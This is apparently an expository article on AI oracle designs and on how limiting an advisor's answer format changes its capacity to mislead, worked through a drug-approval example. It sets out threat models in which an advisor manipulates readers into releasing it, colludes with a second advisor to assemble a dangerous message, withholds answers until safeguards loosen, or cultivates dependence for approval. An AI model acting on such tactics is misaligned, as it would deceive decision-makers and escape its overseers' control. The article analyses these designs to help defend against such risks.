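# How restricting the answer format of AI advisors changes their capacity to mislead

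## Advisors, answer formats and ways of misleading

An AI advisor is an AI system intended to influence the world only through the answers it gives to people, who then decide what to do. Since the mid-2000s, some AI safety researchers have proposed building very powerful systems solely as advisors, reasoning that a system limited to giving answers does harm only if somebody acts on them. The decision-maker is the person or body that asks the question, reads the answer and acts. The answer format is the set of outputs the advisor may give, which might be yes or no, a number, free text, or moves in a debate.

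Designers have two broad ways of dealing with an AI advisor that might mislead. They can try to make it honest, or they can restrict its answer format so that even a dishonest advisor has few ways to mislead. Restricting the format doesn't require anyone to know what goes on inside the system, but it discards information that the decision-maker may have needed. It is also far from clear that this removes the manipulation, which may shift to the wording of the question and the choice among several acceptable answers.

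### One drug, four formats

Suppose a health ministry has to decide whether to approve a new drug for heart failure. Its AI advisor has read the trial records, the manufacturer's submissions and the published work on related drugs. It puts the chance of success at 70%, where success means that patients who take the drug die less often over the three years after approval than comparable patients who don't. It based this estimate partly on two facts about the trial. Patients under 75 got nearly all the benefit, and the trial admitted nobody with weak kidneys, although many people with heart failure have them.

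If the advisor may answer only yes or no, its answer gives the ministry one bit, the information in one choice between two options. The ministry can't tell from a "yes" whether the advisor was 51% or 99% sure. It also may not know whether the advisor was answering "Will the drug work?" or "Should the ministry approve it?", which can easily have different answers. A drug with a 30% chance of working may deserve approval for dying patients who have no other treatment, and one with a 70% chance may deserve rejection if a good treatment already exists.

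A probability carries slightly more information. Since *b* bits can distinguish 2^*b* answers and a whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, "70%" takes just under seven bits. The ministry still learns nothing about kidneys from this number, but it can set its own threshold for approval and, three years after an approval, compare the forecast with what happened.

A free-text report can tell the ministry about the kidneys, the age groups and the possibility of approving the drug only for the kinds of patients in the trial. It is by far the most useful answer the advisor could give, but also the hardest to police, because ten pages hold about 30,000 characters and nobody can vet every possible report of that length in advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted a related difficulty in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is that a system that takes open-ended questions needs some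 way to rank the possible truthful answers by how informative or appropriate they are. Here, something in the advisor has to choose among the many true reports it could write about the drug.

In a structured argument, the advisor presents only one side. For example, it might argue for approval while a second AI argues for rejection, and the ministry, which knows less than either, judges between them. AI researchers call this protocol "debate". The advisor presents the mortality result as strongly as it can, and the ministry hears about the kidneys only if the opponent brings them up.

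### What counts as misleading

From here on, an advisor misleads a decision-maker if its lies, its selection of what to say or its wording leave them with a false belief, or with a worse decision than the advisor's knowledge allowed. This definition depends on the effect on the decision-maker, so even a true statement can be misleading, and staying silent does not always count as misleading.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a small game in which an AI helps someone by withholding information. The AI gives public advice to a defender, whom it wants to help, and an attacker hears the same advice. There are four equally likely states of the world. In two of them only the defender's move matters, and in the other two only the attacker's does. If the AI always announces the state, the defender wins half the time, which is no better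 than with no advice. If it announces the state only when the defender's move matters, and sends the same uninformative message in the other two states, the defender wins three quarters of the time. Withholding the state in those cases doesn't lead the defender to believe anything false.

An advisor can mislead the ministry in several ways. The simplest is to give a false answer, such as reporting 90% when its estimate is 70%. It can also mislead with statements that are each true, which psychologists call paltering. For example, a report might dwell on the fall in deaths among patients under 75 and never mention whom the trial excluded.

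Some answers make themselves come true. If the advisor forecasts failure, cautious hospitals may reserve the drug for patients who are already beyond help, and it fails. If it forecasts success, doctors may start treatment earlier and watch their patients more closely, and it succeeds. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warn against questions where the advisor can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, because it is then determining the outcome more than describing it. A flat "no" can also keep a wrong answer from being discovered. If the ministry rejects the drug, few patients ever take it, and the evidence that would have exposed the error is never produced.

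The remaining way for an advisor to mislead is to influence the question it will later be asked. Suppose that, months earlier, the ministry asked the advisor how to measure success, and the advisor proposed deaths within three years. Had it proposed kidney failure, it might now be answering "no" just as truthfully. None of these answers is false, and restricting the format of the final answer doesn't prevent this kind of influence.

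### Three kinds of advisor

A format may help with one sort of advisor and do nothing about another, so it matters who is answering.

The first kind of advisor is honest but mistaken. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an honest system designed to return probabilities. "Honest" here means calibrated, fair and non-strategic. The data and the system's prior assumptions determine the answer, regardless of the effects it will have. The training data record most sources as claims. For example, they would contain "the manufacturer reported that the drug cut deaths", and the system would have to estimate whether the drug did cut deaths. Such a predictor can still be wrong because its data are thin or its assumptions are bad, and the paper's safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes.

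With this advisor, a narrow format is mostly a disadvantage. If its 70% figure rests on a trial that left out patients it should have included, a written report gives the ministry's own doctors a chance to notice. A bare "yes" removes that chance, and can even mislead the ministry where a report would not have, because the advisor has no way to pass on its doubts.

An advisor trained to win approval poses a different problem. Its answers drift toward what people rate highly, which includes much besides accuracy. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models what this can lead to over a long relationship. Let ε be the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. Each round, the advisor either answers as helpfully as it can or sends a slightly less useful message that builds dependence. The second option lowers immediate approval by *c* but raises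 ε by η(1 − ε). People who already defer to the advisor second-guess it less, so they rate every later answer higher, by α for each unit of ε.

Oberman's worked example sets α = 1, *c* = 0.1 and η = 0.01, and weights each round at 0.95 of the one before. When reliance starts at zero, one dependence-building message lowers the advisor's reward by 0.1. It then adds 0.01 × 0.95 in the next round, 0.01 × 0.95² in the round after, and so on until the session ends. These gains total about 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is less than the initial loss, but about 0.102 in a 16-round session, which is more. The same advisor with the same reward should therefore answer straightforwardly in 15-round sessions and start building dependence in 16-round ones.

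The number 16 comes from the chosen figures, but with other figures the incentive would still depend on how long the relationship lasts. Checking answers one at a time won't reveal this incentive, because a message that builds dependence can recommend exactly what the person was going to do anyway.

Restricting the answer format only partly helps with this advisor. It rules out flattery that takes words, but the advisor can still win approval by saying "yes" to a minister who hopes to hear it. Oberman proves that more reliance never leaves the person with more control, assuming the advisor can recommend anything the person might have done unaided. "Yes" and "no" arguably meet that condition for a ministry that will either approve or reject. In the model, wiping the advisor's influence at short intervals, rather than restricting its answer format, removes the incentive.

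Some evidence suggests that people are more willing to hand a decision to a machine than to another person. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 520 participants discussed a personal decision they were unsure about, either with an AI or with a partner they believed was human. Requests for the partner to make the decision accounted for 13.9% of messages to the AI and 8.1% of messages to the supposed human. These were conversations of six to eight turns about private matters, so they are weak evidence about how a ministry with its own scientists would approach drug approval. They do suggest that some users will ask for a bare verdict even when no designer has restricted the answer format.

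Most oracle designs are meant for an advisor that pursues its own aims. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst. In their model, an arbitrarily intelligent advisor chooses one output from a set, and at least one of those outputs would eventually lead its readers to release it from confinement. Release carries the highest possible reward, so the advisor picks that output. Its methods could include feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that look harmless but nudge the world toward its release. They offer two remedies. A low-bandwidth oracle must pick its answer from a short list its designers wrote in advance, and a counterfactual oracle gets a reward only in the rare cases where nobody reads its answer.

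The model is about escape, a narrower worry than misleading. An advisor that merely wants this drug approved doesn't need to escape, only to have the ministry believe a "yes".

### The oracle proposal and its authors' doubts

In AI safety writing, an oracle is a possibly dangerous AI that is allowed only to answer questions. In *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing list post from December 2005, Bostrom argued that the goal of answering questions looks easier to specify than that of remaking the world in line with what humanity would want. He sketched an instruction to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. One could ask such a machine for drugs to cure cancer.

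Michael Wilson had objected that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan lets it reshape the world through them. Bostrom replied mainly that an unwise person might ask an oracle dangerous questions, but without one would presumably have built a dangerous world-changing AI directly. Bostrom also granted that whoever could ask the questions would hold great power, and that somebody would have to limit the right to ask.

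Three years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, disputed the premise that a question-answerer needs no goals. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, points out that a system good enough to answer hard questions has to decide what to find out, how to think about it, and which of many possible responses to give. That work is goal-directed, even if it doesn't look so from outside. A badly specified goal of answering questions could also go wrong, for instance by leading the system to fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. And because human beings "are not secure systems," sealing the machine off still leaves the people who read its answers exposed.

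The standard reference, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and warns that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. According to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, the paper discusses psychological weaknesses that an oracle could exploit through social engineering, and concludes that oracles are probably safer than unconfined general AI. *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) calls oracles "not particularly safe", because people remain open to traps and manipulation or may come to depend on the machine, but still strictly safer than general AIs.

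Bostrom's 2014 book brought the idea to its widest audience and repeated the earlier caution. According to *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, an oracle whose goals differ from its users' might still be useful, and one that works exactly as intended might still be misused. In the drug example, the ministry might get good advice from an advisor it has no reason to trust, and a perfectly faithful advisor will also answer a ministry that wants to justify a decision it has already made.

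Researchers still disagree about how reassuring this is. Mattsson and colleagues cite the 2012 paper for the view that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle offers little guarantee of safety. That view is compatible with "probably safer than the alternative", but a ministry would interpret the two statements very differently.

### Removal or relocation

One expectation is that narrow formats remove the means of manipulation. Flattery, threats, false urgency and stories tailored to the reader all need words, so a format without words excludes them whatever the advisor's goals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) lists natural language and personalization among the features that make people vulnerable to inappropriate influence, and an answer of "70%" has neither. If only one answer is correct, a faithful advisor also has no choice about what to say.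 *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the Scientist AI, a proposed system without goals of its own. For any question, there is a single correct probability according to the system's model of the world, which leaves it very little freedom in choosing its output. Short answers are also easy to score, so an advisor that lies about events people later observe builds up a bad record.

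The rival expectation is that restricting the answer only moves the manipulation elsewhere. If the ministry does whatever the advisor recommends, a one-bit answer gives the advisor as much control over the decision as a ten-page report. A shorter answer also makes the question more important, because the meaning of "yes" depends entirely on what was asked. Someone chose deaths within three years as the measure of success, and someone left "approve, but only for patients with healthy kidneys" off the list of permitted answers. If the advisor influenced those choices, or if someone who could predict its answers made them, then every answer it gives can be true and the ministry will still approve a drug that it would have restricted after reading the full report.

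## How much harm a short answer can do

The low-bandwidth oracle is the most direct attempt to make an advisor safe by limiting what it can say. It can only choose answers from a fixed list, and Armstrong and O'Rourke require its designers to make sure beforehand that no answer on the list could lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

Designers can build a longer list of permitted answers by vetting each one. They can also estimate the length of the shortest message that could do serious damage and permit everything shorter. They then don't have to read every answer, but the advisor's safety depends on the estimate, and designers who don't trust the estimate have to use a much smaller list than they would like.

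The advisor also needs a reward for picking the right answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the advisor names the one whose shares it predicts will do best over the coming week. If |L| is the number of companies and *r* is the named company's rank at the end of the week, the reward is (|L| − *r*) / (|L| − 1), which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. Investors who hear the answer may bid up the shares, a problem that the counterfactual oracle avoids. The design therefore works best for questions whose top answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

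The reward has to cover only a single episode, meaning one question, one answer and the events that determine how good the answer was. An advisor that also cared about later episodes could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release.

Two advisors can do the same thing together. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one advisor for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each advisor picks from 32 answers that are all safe on their own, but the designers will read the two halves together, and nobody has vetted the 1,024 combinations. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each advisor can supply half of a dangerous message, and both receive the high reward that comes with release.

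Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check the first advisor's answer, then reward that advisor and shut it down before running the next one. This can be very slow. The health ministry measures the heart drug's success over three years, so ten such questions in sequence would take thirty years.

The design has other drawbacks. People can no longer ask whatever they like or talk at length with the advisor to clarify terms, as Armstrong's 2019 forum post *Contest* concedes. The post offered $1,000 for questions that were both safe and useful. In its example of how to work around the limits, a funder with a million candidate projects in AI safety asks the advisor which one to support, funds that project and another picked at random, and rewards the advisor if its choice looks better after a year.

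### The counting bound

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that every answer on the list is safe. Designers will seldom be that sure, so suppose instead that each answer carries a small risk.

Suppose the list has 2^*b* answers and the decision-maker is uncertain which of many possible states the world is in. For each answer *a*, let *p*_*a* be the probability that the world is in a state where giving *a* leads to harm. If someone draws an answer at random, without knowing the state, the chance of harm is *p*, the average of the *p*_*a*. The *p*_*a* therefore add up to 2^*b* × *p*.

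Now replace the random draw with an advisor that knows the state and wants to do harm. It succeeds whenever at least one answer on the list is harmful in the actual state. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so

P(harm) ≤ sum of all *p*_*a* = 2^*b* × *p*.

The advisor reaches this limit only if no two answers are harmful in the same case. For example, if four answers are each harmful in a different one-millionth of cases, an informed advisor can do harm in four cases out of a million. If all four are harmful in the same cases, it can do harm in only one case out of a million, even though it can choose among the answers.

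The derivation is appealing because it uses no facts about the advisor's motives or intelligence. But *p* must be the risk when the ministry treats a randomly drawn answer as the advisor's real advice, because a ministry that knew the answer was random would ignore it.

With *p* at one in a million, the bound works out as follows.

| Answer format | Possible answers | Highest possible chance of harm |
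|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (1 bit) | 2 | 2 in a million |
| Whole-number percentage | 101 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Any four letters | 456,976 | about 46% |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | no guarantee |

At this level of risk, allowing a fifth letter removes all protection. So does letting the advisor choose from Armstrong's list of a million projects, because even though the reply is a single name, choosing one from a million takes almost 20 bits.

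Statisticians use the same inequality for a problem with no hostile advisor. Researchers often look at the result of one analysis before deciding what to test next on the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) examines how much this can increase the risk of error. Suppose the first analysis has |Y| possible results and, for each result fixed in advance, the next analysis would go wrong on a random dataset with probability at most β. If the first result comes from the same data, the next analysis goes wrong with probability at most |Y| × β. The proof makes no assumption about how the first analysis picks its result, so it also covers one that always picks the most damaging result. One can apply the bound to advice by treating the dataset as the state of the world, the first analysis as the advisor and the next analysis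 as the ministry's decision.

Dwork and colleagues also explain why the limit has to be on the number of possible answers. Limiting the average amount of information (the mutual information) gives much weaker protection. Suppose an advisor stays silent on 39 occasions out of 40 and sends a 20-bit message on the other one. It conveys only about two thirds of a bit on average, but that single message may be enough to cause the harm. By their formula, limiting the average to one bit can let a one-in-a-million harm happen up to 2.5% of the time, while a strict one-bit limit keeps it at two in a million.

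### Repeated questions

Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2^20 possible sequences of answers, so they use the same allowance as one 20-bit answer. If a random sequence would lead to harm with probability one in a million, an advisor that chooses all twenty answers might do harm every time.

People can still extract a long message through yes-or-no questions. An official who wanted the full report on the heart drug could ask whether its first letter is in the first half of the alphabet, then keep narrowing it down. At five questions a letter, ten pages would take about 150,000 questions, which nobody would ask, though someone could ask twenty in an afternoon.

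The total limit on harm is lower when the questions are unrelated. Suppose the ministry fixes a list of twenty drugs in advance and asks one question about each, and no answer affects what happens with the other drugs. Each question then has its own two-in-a-million limit, and the limits add up to 40 in a million instead of multiplying. They no longer simply add up if the ministry chooses each question based on earlier answers. Nineteen answers can lead to 524,288 different twentieth questions, and the advisor can steer toward one where it can do harm. Dwork and colleagues prove the general rule that the numbers of possible results at successive steps multiply.

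This is why the single-episode reward matters so much to Armstrong and O'Rourke. If each advisor cares only about its own question, the counting bound applies to each question separately. But that assumes something about what the advisor wants, and the bound was attractive because it needed no such assumption. A ministry that doubts its advisor's motives has to apply the bound to all the answers it has ever acted on, taken together.

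The ministry can still make the allowance last longer. One of Dwork and colleagues' methods uses the fact that a long exchange can be described briefly if nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose the ministry works through twenty drugs in a fixed order and stops at the first "yes". The "yes" can come at any of twenty places or not at all, so only 21 records are possible, and the limit is 21 in a million. If the ministry stops at the second "yes" instead, 211 records are possible. Either rule lets the ministry ask up to twenty questions while using a small fraction of the allowance they would normally use, but the ministry has to commit to the rule before hearing any answers.

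### When one bit is enough

All these figures assume a harm that would almost never happen by chance. Escape might be such a harm, because persuading people to release a machine plausibly takes a very particular message, but bad advice is more likely to occur by chance.

Suppose the ministry is considering a drug with only a 5% chance of working, and the harm is approving it when it doesn't work. A coin toss would produce that mistake 47.5% of the time. The limit is twice that, 95%, and an advisor that knows whether the drug works can reach it by saying "yes" whenever the drug doesn't work. For the heart drug, which has a 70% chance of working, the coin toss does harm 15% of the time and the hostile advisor 30%, which is every case in which the drug fails. If wrongly rejecting a good drug also counts as harm, a coin toss is wrong half the time and the advisor can be wrong every time.

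In these cases the inequality is still true, but it offers no protection.

A longer list doesn't help when only one answer is good. A commenter on *Contest* imagines that a dangerous AI is about to appear somewhere and that one of the permitted answers would lead people to stop it. An advisor that expects this AI to reward it would recommend a different answer. With ten options, a random choice would miss the good one 90% of the time, so the bound is useless here too. Every option might have passed inspection, since none of them causes the disaster.

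The low-bandwidth oracle therefore makes it hard for the advisor to do something strange and elaborate through its answer, but barely limits the advisor's power over a decision that people have already narrowed to two choices. For a ministry worried mainly about manufacturers, lobbying and poor evidence, that power is probably the more pressing danger.

### Limiting choice without a short list

A short list is a poor format for answering a question such as "How should doctors dose this drug?" Some researchers have tried to limit how freely an AI chooses its answer while still allowing long, detailed answers.

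Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, presented in 2016, is the best-known design. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes it as a system that ranks actions by how well they are likely to serve its goal, then picks at random from the top few percent. The ranking starts from a base distribution, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. For the dosing question, the base could be the plans that the ministry's doctors might write.

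Picking from the top 1% makes each plan in that group 100 times as likely as it was before, and every other plan impossible. So no harm can become more than 100 times as likely, however badly the designers specified the goal. Picking from the top 10% caps the increase at 10 times. The arithmetic is the same as for the counting bound, and a factor of 100 corresponds to a little under 7 bits. Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same cap on expected harm does better at the goal.

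Quantilizers have the same weakness as short answers when people use them repeatedly. Two picks from the top 10% can make a harmful pair of actions 100 times as likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on the base distribution. If the doctors' usual plans are already dangerous, capping the risk at 100 times theirs does not make the result safe.

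Current language models offer a partial parallel. Developers can have a model write N answers and keep the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was in the original model, so the possible damage grows with N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that when N is large and the score is imperfect, the chosen answers get worse by the standard the score is meant to measure. Its remedy is to lower the scores of suspect answers, whereas earlier work kept the selection close to what the model would typically write.

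A quantilizer has to make its random pick honestly, and an advisor with its own aims has no reason to do so. Simon Fischer's 2024 proposal, *How to safely use an optimizer*, has the user supply the randomness instead. The user specifies what makes an answer acceptable, in a form that a program can check. The user also draws a random hash function, a rule that assigns every possible answer a number from 0 to *m* − 1. The advisor must find an acceptable answer whose number is 0, which leaves it about one in *m* of the acceptable answers to choose from.

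Suppose there are a trillion acceptable dosing plans, a thousand of them are dangerous, and *m* is a billion. The expected number of dangerous plans that survive is one millionth, so the chance that any survives is at most one in a million. About a thousand acceptable plans remain, and Fischer proves that the chance that none do is less than one in a thousand. If the advisor can choose a dangerous plan only when one survives, even an advisor of unlimited intelligence will almost never be able to choose one.

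The advisor chooses among roughly a thousand surviving plans, which is about 10 bits, and each plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous. By the same counting bound as before, the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most about one in a million. The improvement is that nobody has to write or inspect the plans in advance, and each can be as long as the task requires.

The user has to choose *m*, however, and Fischer admits it isn't clear how. *m* needs to be far larger than the number of dangerous answers but smaller than the number of acceptable ones, and the user knows neither number. Rewording makes this worse, because a dangerous plan that the advisor can phrase in a million ways counts as a million dangerous answers. Fischer calls the technique a last resort and would much prefer that nobody build such an advisor.

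### How rare are dangerous answers?

Fischer expects dangerous answers to be rare because a plan to take over the world is very hard to devise. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* disagrees, arguing that computer systems are normally insecure, so an advisor could escape simply by leaving out a precaution, without an elaborate plan.

The commenter imagines asking for a plan to cure cancer. The advisor's plan is honest and requires large amounts of computing, with the results stored in a database. The plan doesn't include changing the database's default password, and its users don't mention it either. Outsiders find the database within hours, copy the advisor from its backups and strip out its safety training. No step in the plan was malicious, and inspecting the steps wouldn't have revealed that one was missing.

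Even a little malice could then do a lot of harm. Suppose two database programs are equally suitable, but one has a history of insecure defaults. An advisor that makes one hidden choice, to favor the program with that history, recommends it every time and gives true reasons for doing so.

Someone replied in the same thread that this is much more than one bit of freedom in Fischer's scheme. If the random rule leaves two acceptable plans, the advisor can choose between them but can't choose which detail they differ in. That objection is correct. If half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database, the chance that at least one of two randomly selected plans uses it is 75%, not the nearly 100% that the original commenter had assumed. With ten plans left, though, the chance is already 99.9%, so the scheme still fails when dangerous answers are common.

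Fischer responds that this is a different kind of threat, because random restriction removes an intelligent adversary and people can deal with carelessness by ordinary means, such as keeping the advisor's computer off the internet. The commenter answers that people connected language models to the internet anyway. Both points seem right. The technique could be valuable to a careful group with a modest task, and Fischer limits it to goals for which most acceptable answers are safe. Another commenter doubts that such goals include anything ambitious enough to change the world's course, since most projects of that kind involve technology that could also be used to take over the world.

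The size of *p* matters most, and counting answers can't determine it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating, just before an AI acts, an upper limit on the probability that the action will violate a stated safety requirement. A system that did this could reject the plan with the insecure database, however common such plans are, but only if the requirement covers leaks and the estimate is sound.

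Commenters point out that an advisor can also convey information by choosing which questions to refuse. In Fischer's scheme, a user who gets no plan can't tell whether the random rule eliminated every acceptable plan or the advisor is holding one back. The natural response is to lower *m* and ask again. In the dosing example, lowering *m* from a billion to a million raises the limit on the chance of a dangerous survivor from one in a million to one in a thousand. At *m* = 1,000, there is no guarantee left. An advisor can therefore get a dangerous plan through by refusing until *m* is low enough. Fischer suggests comparing several advisors to catch one that is withholding answers, but this fails if they all withhold by the same rule.

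Silence also adds a third option to the yes-or-no format, so thirteen questions have 1,594,323 possible sequences of replies. With *p* at one in a million, the allowance runs out at the thirteenth question instead of the twentieth. If the advisor can choose which of eight days to reply on, each reply can carry another 3 bits. The ministry can remove these extra options by recording silence as "no" and opening every answer at a fixed hour.

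## Yes-or-no answers from an advisor with its own aims

The counting bound assumes that the ministry does whatever the advisor tells it. A sensible ministry would be warier, especially if it knew that the advisor wanted drugs approved. Economists have studied such wary decision-makers since the early 1980s, usually assuming that they know exactly what the advisor wants and draw the correct conclusion from every message. Even under these assumptions, an advisor limited to a single yes-or-no answer can prevent them from gaining anything from what it knows.

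### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both initially put the chance of guilt at 30%. The judge wants to be right, and so convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without further evidence, the judge would always acquit.

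The prosecutor must report the investigation's findings truthfully but can decide how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to order. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate one whose only possible results are "guilty" and "innocent". The result is always "guilty" if the defendant is guilty, but it is also "guilty" three times in seven if the defendant is innocent.

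Out of 100 such defendants, the investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of these 60 results are correct, which is just enough certainty to convict, and so convicts all 60 defendants. The judge does this despite knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

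The judge reasons correctly. Bayes's rule requires only that the judge's beliefs after the investigation average out to the original 30%, and they do, since the judge puts guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in 40. The prosecutor benefits because the judge would have acquitted at 30% anyway, so lowering the belief to zero in some cases loses no convictions.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70 correct verdicts.

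The same numbers work for a ministry that approves drugs it considers at least 50% likely to work. Suppose each drug has a 30% chance of working, and the advisor says "yes" to every drug that works and to three in seven that don't. The ministry will approve 60% of these drugs and do no better than if it had rejected them all. This counts as misleading even though the ministry knows exactly how reliable a "yes" is, because the advisor's knowledge would have allowed much better decisions.

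The ministry's standard of proof limits the advisor more than the format does. If a share *p* of drugs work and the ministry requires certainty *T*, which is higher than *p*, then working drugs must make up at least *T* of the "yes" answers. The advisor can therefore get at most *p*/*T* of drugs approved. If the ministry could bind itself to demand 90% certainty for the drugs with a 30% chance of working, at most a third would get a "yes", and its decisions would be right about 97% of the time. That standard is hard to keep to, because a ministry that only needs 50% certainty has no reason to reject a drug it thinks is 60% likely to work. An advisor that expects the ministry to give in will go back to giving less reliable "yes" answers.

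### Why a longer report adds nothing

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader never needs more messages than the decision-maker has options. Suppose the advisor can write whatever it likes, and two of its possible reports would both lead the ministry to approve. The advisor could replace both with the single word "approve". The ministry would then learn only that the advisor would have sent one of the two reports, and it will still approve because it would have approved after reading either one. Merging all the reports that lead to the same decision leaves one message per option.

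When the decision is between approving and rejecting, a yes-or-no format therefore does not put the persuader at a disadvantage. A longer report could not have raised the approval rate above 60%.

The proof applies to decision-makers who reason perfectly and treat words only as evidence. Flattery and false urgency don't affect such decision-makers in any format, so the model shows that an advisor can still persuade without these tactics, but it can't show what a ministry of ordinary people would gain by excluding them.

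Two messages are also enough for an advisor that shares the ministry's aims, but only if it knows how certain the ministry wants to be.

### Whether an AI advisor can commit

The 60% figure depends on the prosecutor being unable to change the result. A prosecutor who got the answer "innocent" would prefer to report "guilty", and a judge who knew this could happen would stop trusting the reports. Commitment is the economic term for the ability to fix a reporting rule in advance and stick to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's real examples include US law requiring prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favors the accused, and the requirement that researchers register the design of a drug trial before enrolling patients. They prove that a persuader with commitment does at least as well as one in any other communication game, so 60% is the most the advisor here can achieve.

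An AI advisor could meet this condition if its owner trained it to follow a particular rule and then stopped changing it. The ministry could test the advisor on thousands of past applications and measure how often it says "yes" to drugs that fail. If the owner had chosen the three-in-seven rule, the test would reveal it, but the ministry would still approve 60% of the drugs and gain nothing. Auditing the advisor's accuracy can therefore help the owner if nothing else is done, because it makes the owner's commitment credible.

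Ordinary training may not produce such a rule. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an advisor that learns by reinforcement, meaning that it tries different messages and repeats the ones that earn more reward. The decision-maker doesn't know when the advisor is experimenting and interprets its messages as usual, so the advisor never observes how the decision-maker would respond to a new rule. The advisor also learns what to say in each situation separately, ignoring that saying "yes" to more bad drugs makes "yes" less convincing for the good ones. The prosecutor succeeds by taking this effect into account.

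However, developers can train for persuasion more directly. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses data on people persuading one another to build training environments based on the theory of Bayesian persuasion. Reinforcement learning in these environments made even small language models significantly more persuasive.

Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies an institution that sometimes issues its official report and sometimes a message chosen by an interested party, when the audience can't tell which it is getting. Suppose a manufacturer sets the advisor's rule for the drugs with a 30% chance of being good, and can also replace the answer with "yes" in 20% of cases. The ministry would trust a "yes" less if the official rule stayed the same, so the manufacturer changes that rule to give a "yes" to two in seven of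 the bad drugs instead of three. Counting the replaced answers, three in seven of the bad drugs still get a "yes", and the ministry still approves 60% of the drugs.

The manufacturer can keep compensating this way until it replaces three in seven answers. At that point, the official rule is completely truthful. If the manufacturer replaces more, the ministry ignores the advisor and approves nothing.

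### How "yes" changes its meaning

Cheap talk is communication that nobody can verify and that doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff, from a sender whose aims differ from the receiver's. An advisor that cannot commit in advance to how it will answer can offer only cheap talk. If the advisor always wants the ministry to approve, it will always say "yes", and a ministry that knows this will ignore the answer. The advisor can be informative only if its interests partly agree with the ministry's.

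The standard model of this situation comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In its best-known version, the drug's merit is a number ω, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The ministry chooses how widely to offer the drug, from nobody (*a* = 0) to every eligible patient (*a* = 1). Its loss is (*a* − ω)², so it wants *a* to equal ω. The advisor's loss is (*a* − ω − *b*)², so it wants the ministry to offer the drug more widely than that by *b*, the advisor's bias.

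The advisor can't credibly report the exact merit, because if the ministry believed it, the advisor would add *b* to the number. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the advisor reveals only which of several intervals contains ω. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, and the largest possible number of intervals is

N = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*)⌉,

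where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If *b* = 0.12, the expression inside them is about 1.6, so there can be two intervals. If *b* is 0.25 or more, there is only one, and the advisor conveys nothing.

Suppose *b* = 0.12 and the ministry asks, "Is the drug's merit above 0.5?" If it takes the answer literally, it will choose 0.25 after a "no" and 0.75 after a "yes", the midpoints of the two halves. The advisor wants an action of ω + 0.12, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25 whenever ω is above 0.38, so it says "yes" to every such drug.

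Once the ministry notices this, it responds with 0.19 after a "no" and 0.69 after a "yes". The advisor then prefers "yes" for anything above 0.32. After the ministry adjusts again, the cutoff drops to 0.29, and it keeps falling by ever smaller steps.

To find where it stops, let *t* be the final cutoff. The ministry chooses *t*/2 after a "no" and (1 + *t*)/2 after a "yes". At the cutoff, the advisor must be indifferent between the two, so its preferred action, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between them:

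*t* + *b* = (1 + 2*t*)/4, and so *t* = (1 − 4*b*)/2.

With *b* = 0.12, the cutoff is 0.26, so "yes" has come to mean that the merit is above 0.26, even though the ministry asked whether it was above 0.5.

Rewording the question doesn't help. If the ministry asks whether the merit is above 0.7, the same adjustments bring the cutoff back to 0.26. The cutoff depends only on the advisor's bias, as long as the ministry keeps interpreting the answers correctly.

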